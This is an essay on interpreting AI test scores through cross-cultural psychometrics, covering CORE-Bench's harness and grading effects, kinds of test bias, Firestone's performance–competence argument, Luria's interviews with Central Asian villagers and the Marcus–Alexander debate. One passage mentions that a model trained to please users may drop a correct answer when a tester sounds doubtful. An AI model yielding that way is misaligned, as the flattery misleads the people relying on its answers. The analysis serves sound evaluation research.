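# Lessons from cross-cultural psychometrics for interpreting AI test scores

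## What a low test score can mean

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that designs mental tests and works out what their scores measure. When psychologists take a test from one population to another, people who score low may lack the ability it is meant to measure, or they may be unfamiliar with that kind of test. Cross-cultural psychometrics deals with this problem, and researchers who test AI models have run into it too. Many of their tests were first written for humans, and even tests made for machines rely on guesses about how the test-taker will approach the tasks.

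In late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5, a language model that Anthropic had just released, scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI systems can reproduce the results of published scientific papers. On the hardest level, which the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard covers, the system receives a paper's code and must install everything the code depends on, run it, and answer questions about the output. The model may have been unable to do the other tasks, or it may have been able to do many of them but been prevented by the way the test was set up.

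Within days, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the same model in different control software, Claude Code, and the score rose from 42% to 78%. The team behind the leaderboard then rechecked the grading by hand, and *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports a final score of 95%. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* mentions a grader that penalised "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The model could do most of what it had seemed unable to do, but nobody could have known that from the 42% score alone.

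Psychologists have debated the same two explanations for people's scores, without settling the matter as clearly. *Bias and equivalence in cross-cultural assessment* (van de Vijver and Tanzer, 1997) describes two opposing views. Arthur Jensen held that on a suitable test, such as Raven's matrices (puzzles that ask for the missing piece of a pattern), differences between cultural groups reflect real differences in ability. Jane Mercer's view, which fits the same scores, was that groups differ in how familiar they are with common intelligence tests, so researchers cannot compare their scores directly.

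### Capability and performance

A capability is something a person or model can do under at least some reasonable conditions, whether or not a given test shows it. Performance is what the person or model does on a particular test and occasion. Opus 4.5's performance on CORE-Bench nearly doubled in a few days, but its capability stayed the same because the model had not changed.

People can disagree about what counts as "reasonable". Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence, philosophers' usual word for much the same thing, as the capacity to meet a standard "under ideal conditions". This definition is more generous, because ideal conditions could include unlimited time and a prompt so good that nobody would think of it. A model might then have competences that no user ever sees.

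A test genre is a kind of test with its own unstated rules. In one genre, test-takers must reason only from the premises given, even when these are false or silly. In another, they must choose one of four options even when none seems quite right. People who have been to school forget that these are rules, which is one reason the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria's interviews with Central Asian villagers in the 1930s still attract attention.

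Test familiarity is earlier experience with a type of test, not knowledge of the answers to its items. In an OECD chapter on testing across cultures, Ercikan, Por and Guo similarly list the chance to study a topic separately from the chance to "engage with similar kinds of assessments". For AI models, one must also distinguish familiarity from contamination, which is the presence of a test's own questions or answers in a model's training data. A model whose training data include ten thousand multiple-choice papers is familiar with that type of test, but there is contamination only if the paper it is now taking was among them.

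### How a language model takes a test

Language models take in and produce text, so testers have to turn each question into text and each reply into a mark. They usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For each task, the model receives a prompt that states the question and often the rules, sometimes with a few worked examples. The testers also choose an answer format, such as a letter, a number, a paragraph or a working program, and this choice can matter a great deal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether the test-taker understands that someone else holds a mistaken belief. A base model (one without the later training that makes a chatbot) may be unable to reply in the required format but still assign the higher probability to the right completion. When a task takes many steps, testers run the model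 in a harness, which is software, such as Claude Code, that presents the task, carries out the model's actions and may supply tools or memory. Finally, a grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, compares the result with the canonical response, the answer that the test's authors count as correct.

A model's replies vary from run to run, so testers repeat the trial and have to decide how to combine the results. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds three times in four. Over three trials, it has about a 42% chance of succeeding every time and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The second figure is the better guide to whether the agent can do the task at all, but a poor guide to whether one should rely on it. Elicitation means trying to get a model to show what it can do, through prompts, examples, tools or further training.

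### Three kinds of bias

In cross-cultural testing, bias means that a difference in scores does not correspond to a difference in the ability being tested. Van de Vijver and Tanzer give the example of the question "What is the capital of Poland?" It is a fair way to find out how many pupils in each country know that fact, but as a measure of general geographical knowledge it favours pupils who live near Poland. Bias therefore depends on which groups are compared and how the score is used. A test may be biased when comparing Germans with Japanese but not when comparing Germans with Danes. Van de Vijver and Ype Poortinga distinguished three kinds of bias.

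Construct bias means that a test does not measure the same thing in both groups. General intelligence tests concentrate on reasoning, acquired knowledge and memory, while in many non-Western settings social skill is a more prominent part of what people mean by intelligence. Van de Vijver and Tanzer trace the tests' emphasis to Alfred Binet, who was assigned to detect children with learning problems, and think "scholastic intelligence" would be a better name for what the tests cover.

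An AI model's score on a personality questionnaire may not reflect any trait. Human averages on one common five-point questionnaire lie between 2.89 and 3.66, close to the middle of the scale, and some items are scored in reverse. A model that gives the same answer to every item can therefore get a balanced, human-looking profile. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) report this pattern in models trained to follow instructions. They want testers to establish measurement invariance first, which roughly means that equally able test-takers have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to.

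Construct bias can also make a model's score too high. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a few exam questions can test a person's grasp of a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of structured ways. The models it tested defined concepts almost perfectly but struggled to apply them. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people do not, an exam built around human mistakes will miss those misunderstandings.

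Method bias occurs when a test's format, its administration or the choice of participants shifts one group's scores across the whole test. In 1971 Jan Deregowski and Robert Serpell asked Scottish and Zambian children to sort miniature models of animals and vehicles and, in another condition, photographs of those models. The groups did not differ when sorting the models, but the Scottish children scored higher with the photographs. A tester who used only the photographs would have wrongly concluded that the Scottish children were better at sorting.

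A similar problem arose in AI with CORE-Bench, whose team had built one standard harness, CORE-Agent, to compare models on equal terms. Under CORE-Agent, the older Opus 4.1 beat Opus 4.5 by 51% to 42%. Under Claude Code, Opus 4.5 won by 78% to 42%. Using the same harness for every model did not make the comparison neutral, just as using the same photographs for every child did not. The leaderboard's percentages move in steps that imply 45 tasks, and it lists one run for each pairing of model and harness. The nine points that Opus 4.1 lost in Claude Code therefore amount to four tasks and may be luck, but Opus 4.5 gained sixteen tasks. The team was unsure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

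Item bias, also known as differential item functioning, means that a single question is harder for one group than for equally able members of another. Translation often causes it. An English item asked where a bird with webbed feet was most likely to live, but the Swedish version said "swimming feet", which nearly gives away the answer. Badham, Oliveri and Sireci (2025) cite a subtler case in *Navigating Multi-Language Assessments*. The word for "crescent" is common in French, because of the pastry, and in Arabic, because of the symbol of Islam, but rarer and harder in English.

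Translation has also caused AI models to answer test items wrongly. On one item of a physics test, GPT-5.2 chose a wrong answer in 97% of runs, although 87% of first-year students answer it correctly. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) attributes this to an artifact of the English translation. Strictly, this is item bias only if the model does about as well as the students on the rest of the test. Anthropic describes a clearer case involving METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. In some of METR's tasks, agents were told to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it.

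Such items are not always rare. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares versions of MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, in ten languages with the English version. It finds that, on average, 48.3% of the tested items differ significantly in difficulty after controlling for overall ability.

### Why the score alone cannot decide

A numerical illustration, with invented figures, makes the problem exact. Let u be the chance that the test-taker takes a task as its authors intended, and c the chance of solving it if so. Suppose that there is no credit otherwise. Then

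score = u × c.

A test-taker who understands every task and solves 40% of them has u = 1 and c = 0.4, and scores 40%. One who understands half of the tasks and solves 80% of those has u = 0.5 and c = 0.8, and also scores 40%. Any other u and c whose product is 0.4 give the same score. Since u cannot exceed 1, a score of 40% means that c is at least 0.4, luck aside, but it could be as high as 1.

A tester can then change something that raises only u, such as the wording of the instructions. If everyone understands every task afterwards, the test-taker with c = 0.4 stays at 40% and the one with c = 0.8 rises to 80%. Even a partial improvement helps. If the second test-taker's u rises from 0.5 to 0.75, their score rises from 40% to 60%, and a tester who doesn't know either value of u can still conclude that c is at least 0.6.

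This inference holds only if the new instructions change u, the model's understanding of the question, without changing c, its ability to solve it. A worked example may change both, because it can clarify what the question wants and also teach the method of solving it. A rise from 40% to 60% could then mean that c went from 0.4 to 0.6 and u was 1 all along. An unchanged score is also ambiguous, because the new instructions may have been no clearer than the old ones. It is weak evidence about c until several different, good attempts to clarify the question have left the score unchanged.

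Guessing and grading mistakes also affect scores on real tests. On a four-option test, a confused test-taker still gets about a quarter right by guessing, which would raise the score of the one with u = 0.5 from 40% to 52.5%. Opus 4.5's last increase on CORE-Bench, from 78% to 95%, came only from a change in marking. The model's answers were the same, so neither u nor c changed.

### Firestone's argument

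In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone made the general case for treating machine failures this way. He started from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between what a system knows and what it does. For example, a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows English grammar. Firestone thought researchers comparing people with image-recognition networks had neglected this distinction. They took bizarre machine errors as proof that the networks process images quite differently from people, without asking whether both had faced the same constraints on what they could see and how they could answer.

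Psychologists who study infants and animals learned long ago to ask whether a low score means that an ability is missing or that the test hides it. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. Poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. But fair testing can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired its syntax.

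Firestone's advice for comparisons with machines is to put human limits on the machine, or machine limits on the human, or to give each a task that suits it. He had an example of each:

- Tiny alterations to a picture, invisible to people, can make a network call a cat a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the networks, the alterations needed to fool them became doglike enough to fool people who saw the picture briefly.
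- Networks label some meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "school bus". People who had to choose from the network's own list of labels agreed with it more often than chance would predict.
- People recognise an object in ever smaller crops of a photograph until, at some critical size, they suddenly cannot. Networks declined gradually on the same crops, but dropped just as sharply on crops chosen to suit networks.

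Agreement above chance is a modest result. These findings remove some bad reasons for thinking that the networks see differently from people, but they do not show that the networks see as people do. One failure remained under fairer testing. Nine networks of the type then standard in machine vision stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. People and networks had the same two answers to choose from, the images were simple, and ducklings and pigeons manage similar tasks. Firestone concluded that the difference was probably deep, but allowed that a more accommodating test might overturn this conclusion.

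Millière and Rathkopf apply the argument to language models. They complain that researchers all warn that a model may pass a test without the competence, but few allow that it may fail despite having it. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a failure always shows a lack of the ability under test. One of their examples is an experimental model that refines its internal state in repeated steps before it answers. Asked what was too big for the mason jars, glow sticks or jars, it favoured the wrong answer after a few steps and the right one after more. Whether to count a limit on steps as external to the ability depends partly on what one wants to know, since someone who needs quick answers has reason to care about the early failure.

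### What each error costs

Suppose CORE-Bench had measured skill at breaking into computer networks. A developer who saw a score of 42% might have released the model with light safeguards, and within days someone with another harness would have had a system nearly twice as good at breaking in. Wrongly judging a capability absent creates this false assurance. The mistake is hard to notice because a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill for reasons unrelated to that skill looks just like a safe one, and nobody has much reason to keep testing. The problem may be worst for the strongest models. The CORE-Bench team found that many grading errors surfaced only when agents became good enough to solve tasks in unexpected ways.

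Excusing every failure causes a different problem. If "it did not take the task as intended" is always an acceptable reply, no score can count against a claim of capability. In the notation of the illustration, anyone free to pick u after seeing the score can make c as high as they like. Anthropic comes close to this in its advice on testing, where it says that a 0% success rate over many trials with frontier models is most often the sign of a broken task. That is a sensible reason to check the task, which Anthropic recommends doing by writing a reference solution that passes the graders, proving that the task is solvable. But if testers used the advice as a rule for interpreting zeros, they would find it nearly impossible to discover that a model cannot do something.

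Sühr and colleagues borrow a standard from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who wanted theories to face tests that they could easily fail. A claim of hidden capability can meet this standard if its defenders say in advance what change should reveal the capability. After CORE-Bench, the harness is an obvious candidate, and METR tested it in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. If METR's own simpler harnesses had been limiting Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, then Claude Code and Codex, built by the models' developers, should have produced longer horizons. Neither seems to have done so, so the harness is a poor explanation for those two models' failures on METR's tasks.

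## Luria's interviews in Central Asia and their use in arguments about AI

In 1931 and 1932, Alexander Luria's team gave logic problems to villagers in Soviet Central Asia. When a villager would not answer, the interviewer repeated the problem and asked what followed from the words alone. Some people then gave the expected answer, while others still refused. Psychologists still disagree about what the refusals mean. In 2022 the refusals also came up in a dispute over the mistakes of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had announced in 2020.

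Luria was working with Lev Vygotsky, who held that people get their higher mental abilities, such as abstract reasoning, from the culture around them. The two wanted evidence on an argument that was already old. The French philosopher Lucien Lévy-Bruhl thought that people in nonliterate societies reason by different rules and are indifferent to contradiction. The English psychologist W. H. R. Rivers thought that they reason by the same rules as everyone else and only divide the world into different categories. Luria, in *The Making of Mind*, complains that both sides had little to go on but the anecdotes of explorers and missionaries. (The book came out in 1979, after his death, and Kölbl and Métraux (2025), in *Multiple Lurias*, argue that it is not a true autobiography.)

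The Soviet state was collectivising the farms of Uzbekistan and Kirghizia, opening schools and drawing women into public life. These changes had reached some people before others, which let Luria compare five groups: illiterate women in remote villages, illiterate peasants who still farmed for themselves, women on short kindergarten courses, barely literate activists on collective farms, and women at a teacher-training school. He expected the two illiterate groups to think in terms of familiar objects and their uses, and the other three to have begun to think abstractly.

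### A test in the form of a conversation

Luria worried that strangers with odd questions would perplex people or make them suspicious, and that isolated tests might misrepresent their "actual capabilities". So his team held long conversations in tea houses and around evening campfires instead of giving standard tests. They introduced the tasks gradually, presenting them much like the riddles villagers already knew. Women interviewed the women, since men could not enter their quarters. An assistant sat nearby taking notes, and even a brief session took half a day.

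When someone answered, the interviewer asked how they had reached that answer, offered hints, and quoted an imaginary opponent who had answered differently. Often two or three villagers debated the question among themselves, and the notes included their debate.

Most of the tasks had more than one sensible solution, so that the choice would show how the person was thinking. One set of pictures showed a glass, a saucepan, a bottle and a pair of spectacles. Khan (2014), in *On One Expedition for the Study of Cognitive Processes*, retells an interview in which the interviewer hinted that the spectacles were the odd one out because the other things were kitchenware. The villager preferred to remove the bottle, which might have vodka in it. Schooled people removed the saucepan because everything else was made of glass. Luria counted that as a good abstract answer because he was scoring the principle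 behind the choice, which a list of correct answers could not have captured.

### Sorting hammers and logs

Rakmat, an illiterate thirty-year-old peasant, looked at drawings of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet and said they were all alike. He explained that they all had to stay, because you need the saw to saw and the hatchet to split. The interviewer suggested, as an analogy, that a child does not belong in a group with three adults. Rakmat replied that the boy must stay, because he could run and fetch things while the others worked.

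The next set was three wheels and a pair of pliers. Rakmat agreed that the pliers did not look like the wheels and that one word would not cover both, but he kept them together because a wheel might need tightening. The interviewer went back to the first set and said that another man had picked the hammer, saw and hatchet. "Probably he's got a lot of firewood," said Rakmat. When the interviewer asked if those three weren't all tools, Rakmat agreed that they were, but said that without wood you can't build anything.

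By the end he had accepted the category, the word for it and the fact that the log fell outside it, but he didn't see why this should decide which objects belong together. His answers suggest that he understood the category and preferred to sort another way. The same can't be said of three other villagers, who insisted that a log is a tool. One of them explained that they call everything they need "tools". Luria took this as a sign that they used words differently, to group things by use instead of by kind. But the Uzbek word may simply have had a wider meaning than the Russian one, which would be a fault in the test item.

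Khan reprints Luria's counts. Of 26 illiterate villagers, 21 grouped the pictures by practical use, one grouped them by category and four mixed the two methods. Of ten semiliterate collective farm activists, seven grouped by category and three mixed the methods. All twelve young people, who had only a year or two of school, grouped by category.

Another task was to group coloured skeins of wool. Luria later recalled that many uneducated people, especially women, refused outright because no two skeins were alike. But the percentages in Khan's reprint work out to only two refusals among eleven village women. Three arranged the wool in rows of shades, and six sorted it by basic colour, as the schooled groups did.

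### White bears

A syllogism is an argument in which a conclusion follows from two premises. Luria's most famous interview about syllogisms is with a 37-year-old villager, and it began with a question about cotton, a crop the man knew. The interviewer told him that cotton grows only where it is hot and dry and that England is cold and damp, then asked whether cotton could grow there. The man said he didn't know, because he had only been in Kashgar. When the interviewer pressed him, he said that if it was cold there, cotton wouldn't grow. Pressed again, he said that people like him had never been anywhere, so they couldn't tell whether England was hot or cold.

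On a written test this would be a wrong answer or a blank. Yet the man knew the rule and applied it correctly to a cold country, but he would not accept a stranger's word that England is cold.

The interviewer then told the man that in the far north, where there is snow, all bears are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north and always has snow. He asked what colour the bears there are. The man answered that there are different sorts of bears. When the interviewer repeated the problem, the man said that he had seen a black bear and no others, and that each place has its own animals. Asked a third time, he said, "We always speak only of what we see." The interviewer then asked what his own words implied. The man replied that only someone who had been there could answer. If a man of sixty or eighty had seen a white bear and told people about it, they could believe him, but he himself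 had never seen one and could not say.

A young Uzbek who was listening then said that, going by the interviewer's words, the bears there were white. The interviewer asked which of them was right. The older man answered with the saying that a cock does what it knows how to do, and he would go no further.

His refusal was itself a decent deduction. He reasoned that only people who have seen a place can speak about it, that he had not seen Novaya Zemlya, and that he therefore could not speak about it. He also considered an imaginary old traveller and worked out whether to believe him. The exchange strongly suggests that he could reason from a general rule to a case. He may still have been unable, or merely unwilling, to do so from a premise that nobody he trusted had vouched for.

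### What the counts suggest

Luria used some syllogisms close to the villagers' experience, such as the one about cotton, and others on unfamiliar matters, such as the bears. Arithmetic problems came in two similar kinds. Where someone failed at first, the interviewer helped. For syllogisms, the help was the prompt to conclude something from his words. For arithmetic, he restated the problem in concrete terms. Khan gives these results for the illiterate villagers:

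| Problems | People | Solved at once | Solved after help | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms close to experience | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Syllogisms on unfamiliar content | 15 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Arithmetic close to experience | 16 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Arithmetic at odds with experience | 16 | 3 | 1 | 12 |

A comparison group of young activists from collective farms solved all the syllogisms, though Khan gives its size as fifteen in one place and five in another.

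The syllogism rows are easier to interpret with the formula score = u × c, where u is the share of a group who take the problem as intended and c is the share of those people who can then solve it. On familiar content, the score rose from 9 out of 15 to 15 out of 15 after the prompt. The prompt contained no facts about cotton and no lesson in logic, so it plausibly raised only u. If so, c was 1 all along, and the first score was low because u was 0.6.

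On unfamiliar content the score rose from 2 out of 15 to 6 out of 15, so c was at least 0.4. The other nine people's failure has two possible explanations. They may never have accepted that they should answer from the words alone, in which case their u was still zero and the test gave no information about their c. Or they may have accepted this and been unable to do it. Their success with familiar content favours the first explanation, but only if reasoning about cotton and reasoning about unseen bears draw on the same ability, which Luria denied.

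The successes after the prompt may also be a little inflated. Whether cotton can grow in England is a yes-or-no question, and a person who is asked it repeatedly after saying "yes" may well try "no". The answer to the bears problem is harder to guess because it allows many colours, but the interviewer had mentioned only one.

### Missing logic or an unfamiliar game

Luria gave three reasons for the refusals. Villagers distrusted premises that did not come from their own experience. They heard "all bears are white" as a report about particular bears, not as a rule without exceptions. As a result, they treated the problem as three unconnected statements.

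Luria had evidence for the last point, because he asked people to repeat each problem before they answered it. One problem stated that precious metals do not rust and that gold is a precious metal. One villager repeated only two questions, whether precious metals rust and whether gold does, and another reversed the first premise, so neither had the stated premises to reason from. The man from Kashgar, by contrast, understood quite well what the interviewer wanted him to believe.

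Luria concluded that such villagers "had not acquired the syllogism as a device for making logical inferences". In his view, schooling and collective work gave people a form of reasoning that they had lacked. Michael Cole (1976), in his *Foreword* to the English edition of Luria's results, compares this with research in the tradition of the Swiss developmental psychologist Jean Piaget, which explained differences between cultures in the same way as differences between younger and older children. Cole doubted that these people had acquired new modes of thought, and believed they were applying modes they already had to the special problems and talk of an experiment.

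Sylvia Scribner, who worked with Cole among the Kpelle of Liberia, also saw the logic problem as a kind of talk with its own rules. Khan quotes one of their interviews, in which a Kpelle man heard that Spider and Black Deer always eat together and that Spider is eating, and had to say whether Deer is eating too. He explained that deer walk in the forest all day, eat green leaves and then rest. His answer is sensible as natural history, and is wrong only to someone who knows that the question tests reasoning from the stated premises.

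Luria and Cole disagree about where the formula should count a person's willingness to reason from a premise they cannot check. Luria treats it as part of the ability, so a person who won't do it has a low c, while Cole treats it as part of knowing the test genre and so includes it in u. The counts support Cole's view for everyone who succeeded after the prompt, since nobody acquires a new form of reasoning from one sentence, but they don't settle the question for the nine who never answered. If Cole is right, presenting the problem in a better way should get many of those nine to answer too. Later experimenters tried this by setting the problems on a distant planet.

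Language Log's *One question, two answers, three interpretations* (2008) compares three interpretations of the sorting answers. The makers of intelligence tests treat sorting by category as a sign of ability, while Luria treated it as a sign of modernisation. The psychologist Richard Nisbett and his colleagues, who found similar differences between Americans and East Asians, treat it as reflecting a lasting difference between cultures.

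### Doubts about the evidence

The groups were small, and they differed in much more than schooling. The activists had run collective farms, planned production and dealt with outsiders, so Luria could not separate the effect of a year of lessons from the effect of this work. He also did not assign people to groups, and those who took courses and accepted posts in 1931 may already have liked novelty or got on well with officials.

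A more serious worry is that the people interviewed may have distrusted the interviewers. Proctor (2016), in *Revolutionary Thinking*, draws on Luria's travel diary, in which Luria noted with bewilderment that people often met his team with hostility. Kirghiz women begged the psychologists not to bewitch their children. The team spoke to people through interpreters, and Proctor argues that after decades of tsarist rule and ten years of Bolshevik rule, Uzbeks had good reasons for their opinions of visiting Russians. A commenter at Language Log argued that when someone in authority asks you trick questions, you stick to what you have seen for yourself, as if you were in court. If so, the collective farm activists may have done better partly because they were more willing to cooperate.

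Luria knew of this danger and tried to reduce it by talking with people in tea houses and around campfires. This probably helped, but after an afternoon of friendly talk the visitors were still strangers from Moscow. "I have never been there" is an honest reason for not answering, but it is also a very safe thing to say to such visitors.

Luria invited several foreign psychologists on the second expedition, but only Kurt Koffka came (Ratcliff and van der Veer, 2025, *Alexander Luria and Jean Piaget*). Koffka was a founder of Gestalt psychology, which looked for laws of perception common to all people. Both men showed optical illusions to uneducated Uzbeks. According to Proctor, Luria concluded that the illusions did not work on them, while Koffka found the same results as in the West and attributed the exceptions to suspicion of the experimenters. In other words, Koffka thought Luria had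 mistaken method bias for a difference in perception. Each man found what his theory predicted, so neither result deserves much trust. Luria's book never mentions that Koffka took part, which does not help his case.

Soviet critics attacked the work for other reasons. P. Razmyslov argued in 1934 that the data could be read as an insult to the villagers. An official committee, which had interviewed members of the expedition, pronounced the research pseudoscientific, reactionary and anti-Marxist, and Luria could not publish the results in full until 1974. These verdicts were political and are little evidence of whether the villagers could reason. But because of them, nobody could check the results while many villages were still unschooled.

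*Vygotsky, Luria, and Cross-Cultural Research in the Soviet Union* (van der Veer, 2021) shows that earlier Soviet studies used similar methods and reached similar conclusions. This provides some indirect support, but those studies may have had the same faults.

Colleagues often urged Luria to repeat the study forty years later, but he thought schooling would have evened out the differences by then. Glozman (2018), in *A reproduction of Luria's expedition*, describes an attempt with thirty people in northern Kamchatka, using the same tests of classification and generalisation. All thirty had been to primary school, so the study could not repeat Luria's most important comparison, between people with and without schooling. Nomadic herders and settled people with equal schooling differed on some neuropsychological tests, and Glozman concluded that conditions of life matter as much as literacy.

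### The villagers and GPT-3

In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, argued with the blogger Scott Alexander about whether such models could ever learn to reason. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had collected prompts that GPT-3 got wrong. In one, a lawyer with a stained suit owns a clean and stylish bathing suit, and GPT-3 recommended wearing it to court. Alexander had retested six of these prompts on a newer version, which got four right.

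Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, accepted that the models were improving but argued that fixing any number of particular errors would not fix their cause, which was that the models had no internal model of how the world works. He also passed on Davis's objection that Alexander had retested only questions that the old version got wrong, so he could not have noticed whether answers to other questions had got worse. Any test-taker whose answers vary from day to day will seem to improve on such a retest.

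In his June 2022 reply, *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander argued that GPT-3's errors could not show that the approach was a dead end, because people's reasoning also starts out poor. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, against GPT-3's 63%. He then quoted Luria's interviews with villagers about bears, camels, chickens and fish. He concluded that people start with abilities weaker than logic, probably a kind of predictive pattern-matching, and develop logic from them if they live in a culture that practises abstract thought. He thought a larger GPT might develop in the same way, though he put his confidence in this picture at close to 50-50.

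Luria's evidence is weaker support for this argument than it looks. Alexander's dialogues match, almost word for word, paraphrases by the psychologist James Flynn that Language Log had reproduced. That version ends the bears interview before the young Uzbek answers "white", and it leaves out that six of fifteen villagers eventually solved such problems. The argument also depends on Luria's interpretation. If Cole is right, the villagers could already reason deductively and were declining to play a game, so they are not an example of logic growing out of something simpler.

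GPT-3 also failed in nearly the opposite way to the man from Kashgar, since he would not speak about what he had not seen and it would speak about anything. When Davis asked when Sally's dead cow would be alive again, GPT-3 answered that it would take nine months. A defender could still say that GPT-3 misunderstood what sort of question this was, but would need evidence from GPT-3 itself, because the interviews with the villagers provide none. Alexander had a better and simpler argument, which was that each model had done better than the last and nobody had shown why this should stop.

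Marcus answered the point about Luria in a footnote to *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*. He wrote that the villagers matter only if the aim is to copy people, faults included. He added that nobody should get credit for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, by building something that makes human mistakes in arithmetic. His reply is fair if the question is whether GPT-3 was any good, but it doesn't address Alexander's question, which was whether a system that reasons badly now might reason well later.

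Alexander gave a 97% chance that by 2030 there would be a language model that Marcus would admit was significantly better, and a 66% chance of one that made few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. He also made three predictions about the first system that most people would agree to call AGI. He gave a 90% chance that it would descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3, 66% that it would also need no shift towards Marcus's favoured approach, which adds explicit symbols and rules to neural networks, and 40% that it would need no new paradigm at all. Marcus put the chance that AI needs a new paradigm at 90%, and accepted the last two predictions as bets.

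As of December 2026, Alexander's first prediction has come true, years early. Opus 4.5, already a year old, did work on CORE-Bench that required much of the practical reasoning GPT-3 lacked. His second prediction will probably come true too, though people could argue for a long time about what counts as embarrassing. The other three can't be judged until there is some agreement about AGI.

Even then the bets may be hard to settle. Marcus said he would count it as a paradigm shift if a language model became one component of a larger system, with a memory for symbols that it could read and write. A model in a harness such as Claude Code, which lets it keep files and run programs, arguably fits that description. Alexander had allowed for additions that let a model do more than handle short strings of text, and a harness is arguably one of them.

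Marcus's record is mixed. He was right that GPT-4 would still make plenty of mistakes, which Alexander had never disputed. So far he has been largely wrong to expect that models of this family would remain poor at practical reasoning. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, he maintained that more data does not solve the core problems and said that the big companies were disappointed with their training runs. Models have continued to improve quickly since then, but some of the improvement came from new training methods and from tools, so it does not refute his narrower claim that size alone would not be enough.

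In *Solving Syllogisms is Not Intelligence*, Sheridan Feucht (2025) draws a different lesson from the same interviews. Critics of language models often treat logic as the core of general intelligence. Feucht doubts that it can be, because Luria's villagers managed their lives well without caring for it. To help educated readers feel the villagers' reluctance, Feucht uses an example from the psychologist Ruth Byrne. Amy will stay late at the library if she has an essay to write, and she will also stay late there if the library is open. She has an essay to write. It follows logically that she will stay late, because having an essay is enough. But 62% of Byrne's participants did not draw that conclusion, and neither did Feucht, who wanted to know whether the library was open.

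This example supports Cole's side more strongly than anything in Alexander's post. People who can handle "all cats are mammals" without trouble stop reasoning from the words alone as soon as the words remind them of a real library. So u depends on the problem as well as on the person or culture. Feucht's larger claim, that syllogisms are a poor measure of intelligence, is about construct bias. It makes a model's failure at syllogisms matter less, but gives no reason to think that the model can actually do them.

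### Asking test-takers for their reasons

Whereas the man from Kashgar had a good reason for his wrong answer, another of Luria's villagers reached the right answer without deducing it from the premises. He was told that there are no camels in Germany and that the city of B. is in Germany. He first guessed that a large city ought to have camels, but after more questions he decided that there was probably no room for them. A test that recorded only his final answer, "no camels," would have credited him with the deduction.

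Cole knew of no other cross-cultural research that used Luria's methods, with their guided probing, imaginary opponents and arguments among bystanders. The methods have stayed rare, and *What Is Going Through Your Mind?* reports that a January 2018 search of a psychology database found only six journal articles that combined thinking aloud or verbal protocols with culture. Part of the reason is no doubt that each brief session needs half a day. It is also hard to compare people who have each had a different conversation, and an interviewer who keeps offering hints may teach what he is trying to measure.

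AI testers can get something similar with much less effort, because they can read everything a model wrote and did during a test. This is how the CORE-Bench team found that correct work had been losing marks. A record of the commands an agent ran is good evidence of what it did, but the model's account of why it did so is weaker evidence. A language model produces explanations the same way it produces any other text, and it has learned from many human explanations what a respectable reason sounds like. If a model declined to answer the white-bears problem because, it said, it had never been to the north, it might only be repeating Luria's interview, which has been in print for fifty years. Pressing the model harder could also mislead the tester, since a model trained to please its users may abandon a right answer when the tester sounds doubtful.

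A stated reason is still useful as a guess to test. Suppose a model gets a syllogism wrong, and its stated reason is that it rejected a premise as false. The tester can substitute a true premise, or one about invented animals, and keep the logic the same. If the model fails just as often, the false premise was not the cause. Luria could not do this cleanly, because the villagers he interviewed had already heard the first question by the time he asked the second. A model can start each attempt with no memory of the previous one. Researchers have since run experiments of this kind on language models, using syllogisms among other problems.

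## Experiments on people that keep the problem and change its presentation

Luria could not take back a question once a villager had heard it. Later psychologists avoided this difficulty by giving different people different versions of the same problem, changing only the wording, materials or medium while trying to keep the required reasoning fixed. If a group that scored low on one version does much better on another, the low score may have understated what its members could do.

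In *Culture and Memory*, Cole and Gay (1972) describe how little one can learn from a single version of a test. They read twenty everyday words, five each for foods, utensils, tools and clothes, to ten Kpelle adults in Liberia and asked them to repeat as many as they could. Over five rounds, the adults' average rose from 9.1 words to 10.8, and that of American college students with a similar list rose from 12.9 to 18.7. The students also tended to recall foods with foods and tools with tools, while the Kpelle adults recalled the words in close to random order.

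Cole and Gay concluded only that the two groups recalled nouns differently, which they called "neither interesting nor profound". They quote a rule from the psychologist Donald Campbell: "No comparison of a single pair of natural objects is interpretable." The groups also differed in schooling, language, wealth and experience of being tested. Any of these might explain the gap, so it doesn't show that the Kpelle had poor memories or learned slowly.

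When both groups also attempt a second version of the problem, the gap between their scores can stay the same, shrink, vanish or reverse. Some of these outcomes are much more informative than others.

### Bears on a distant planet

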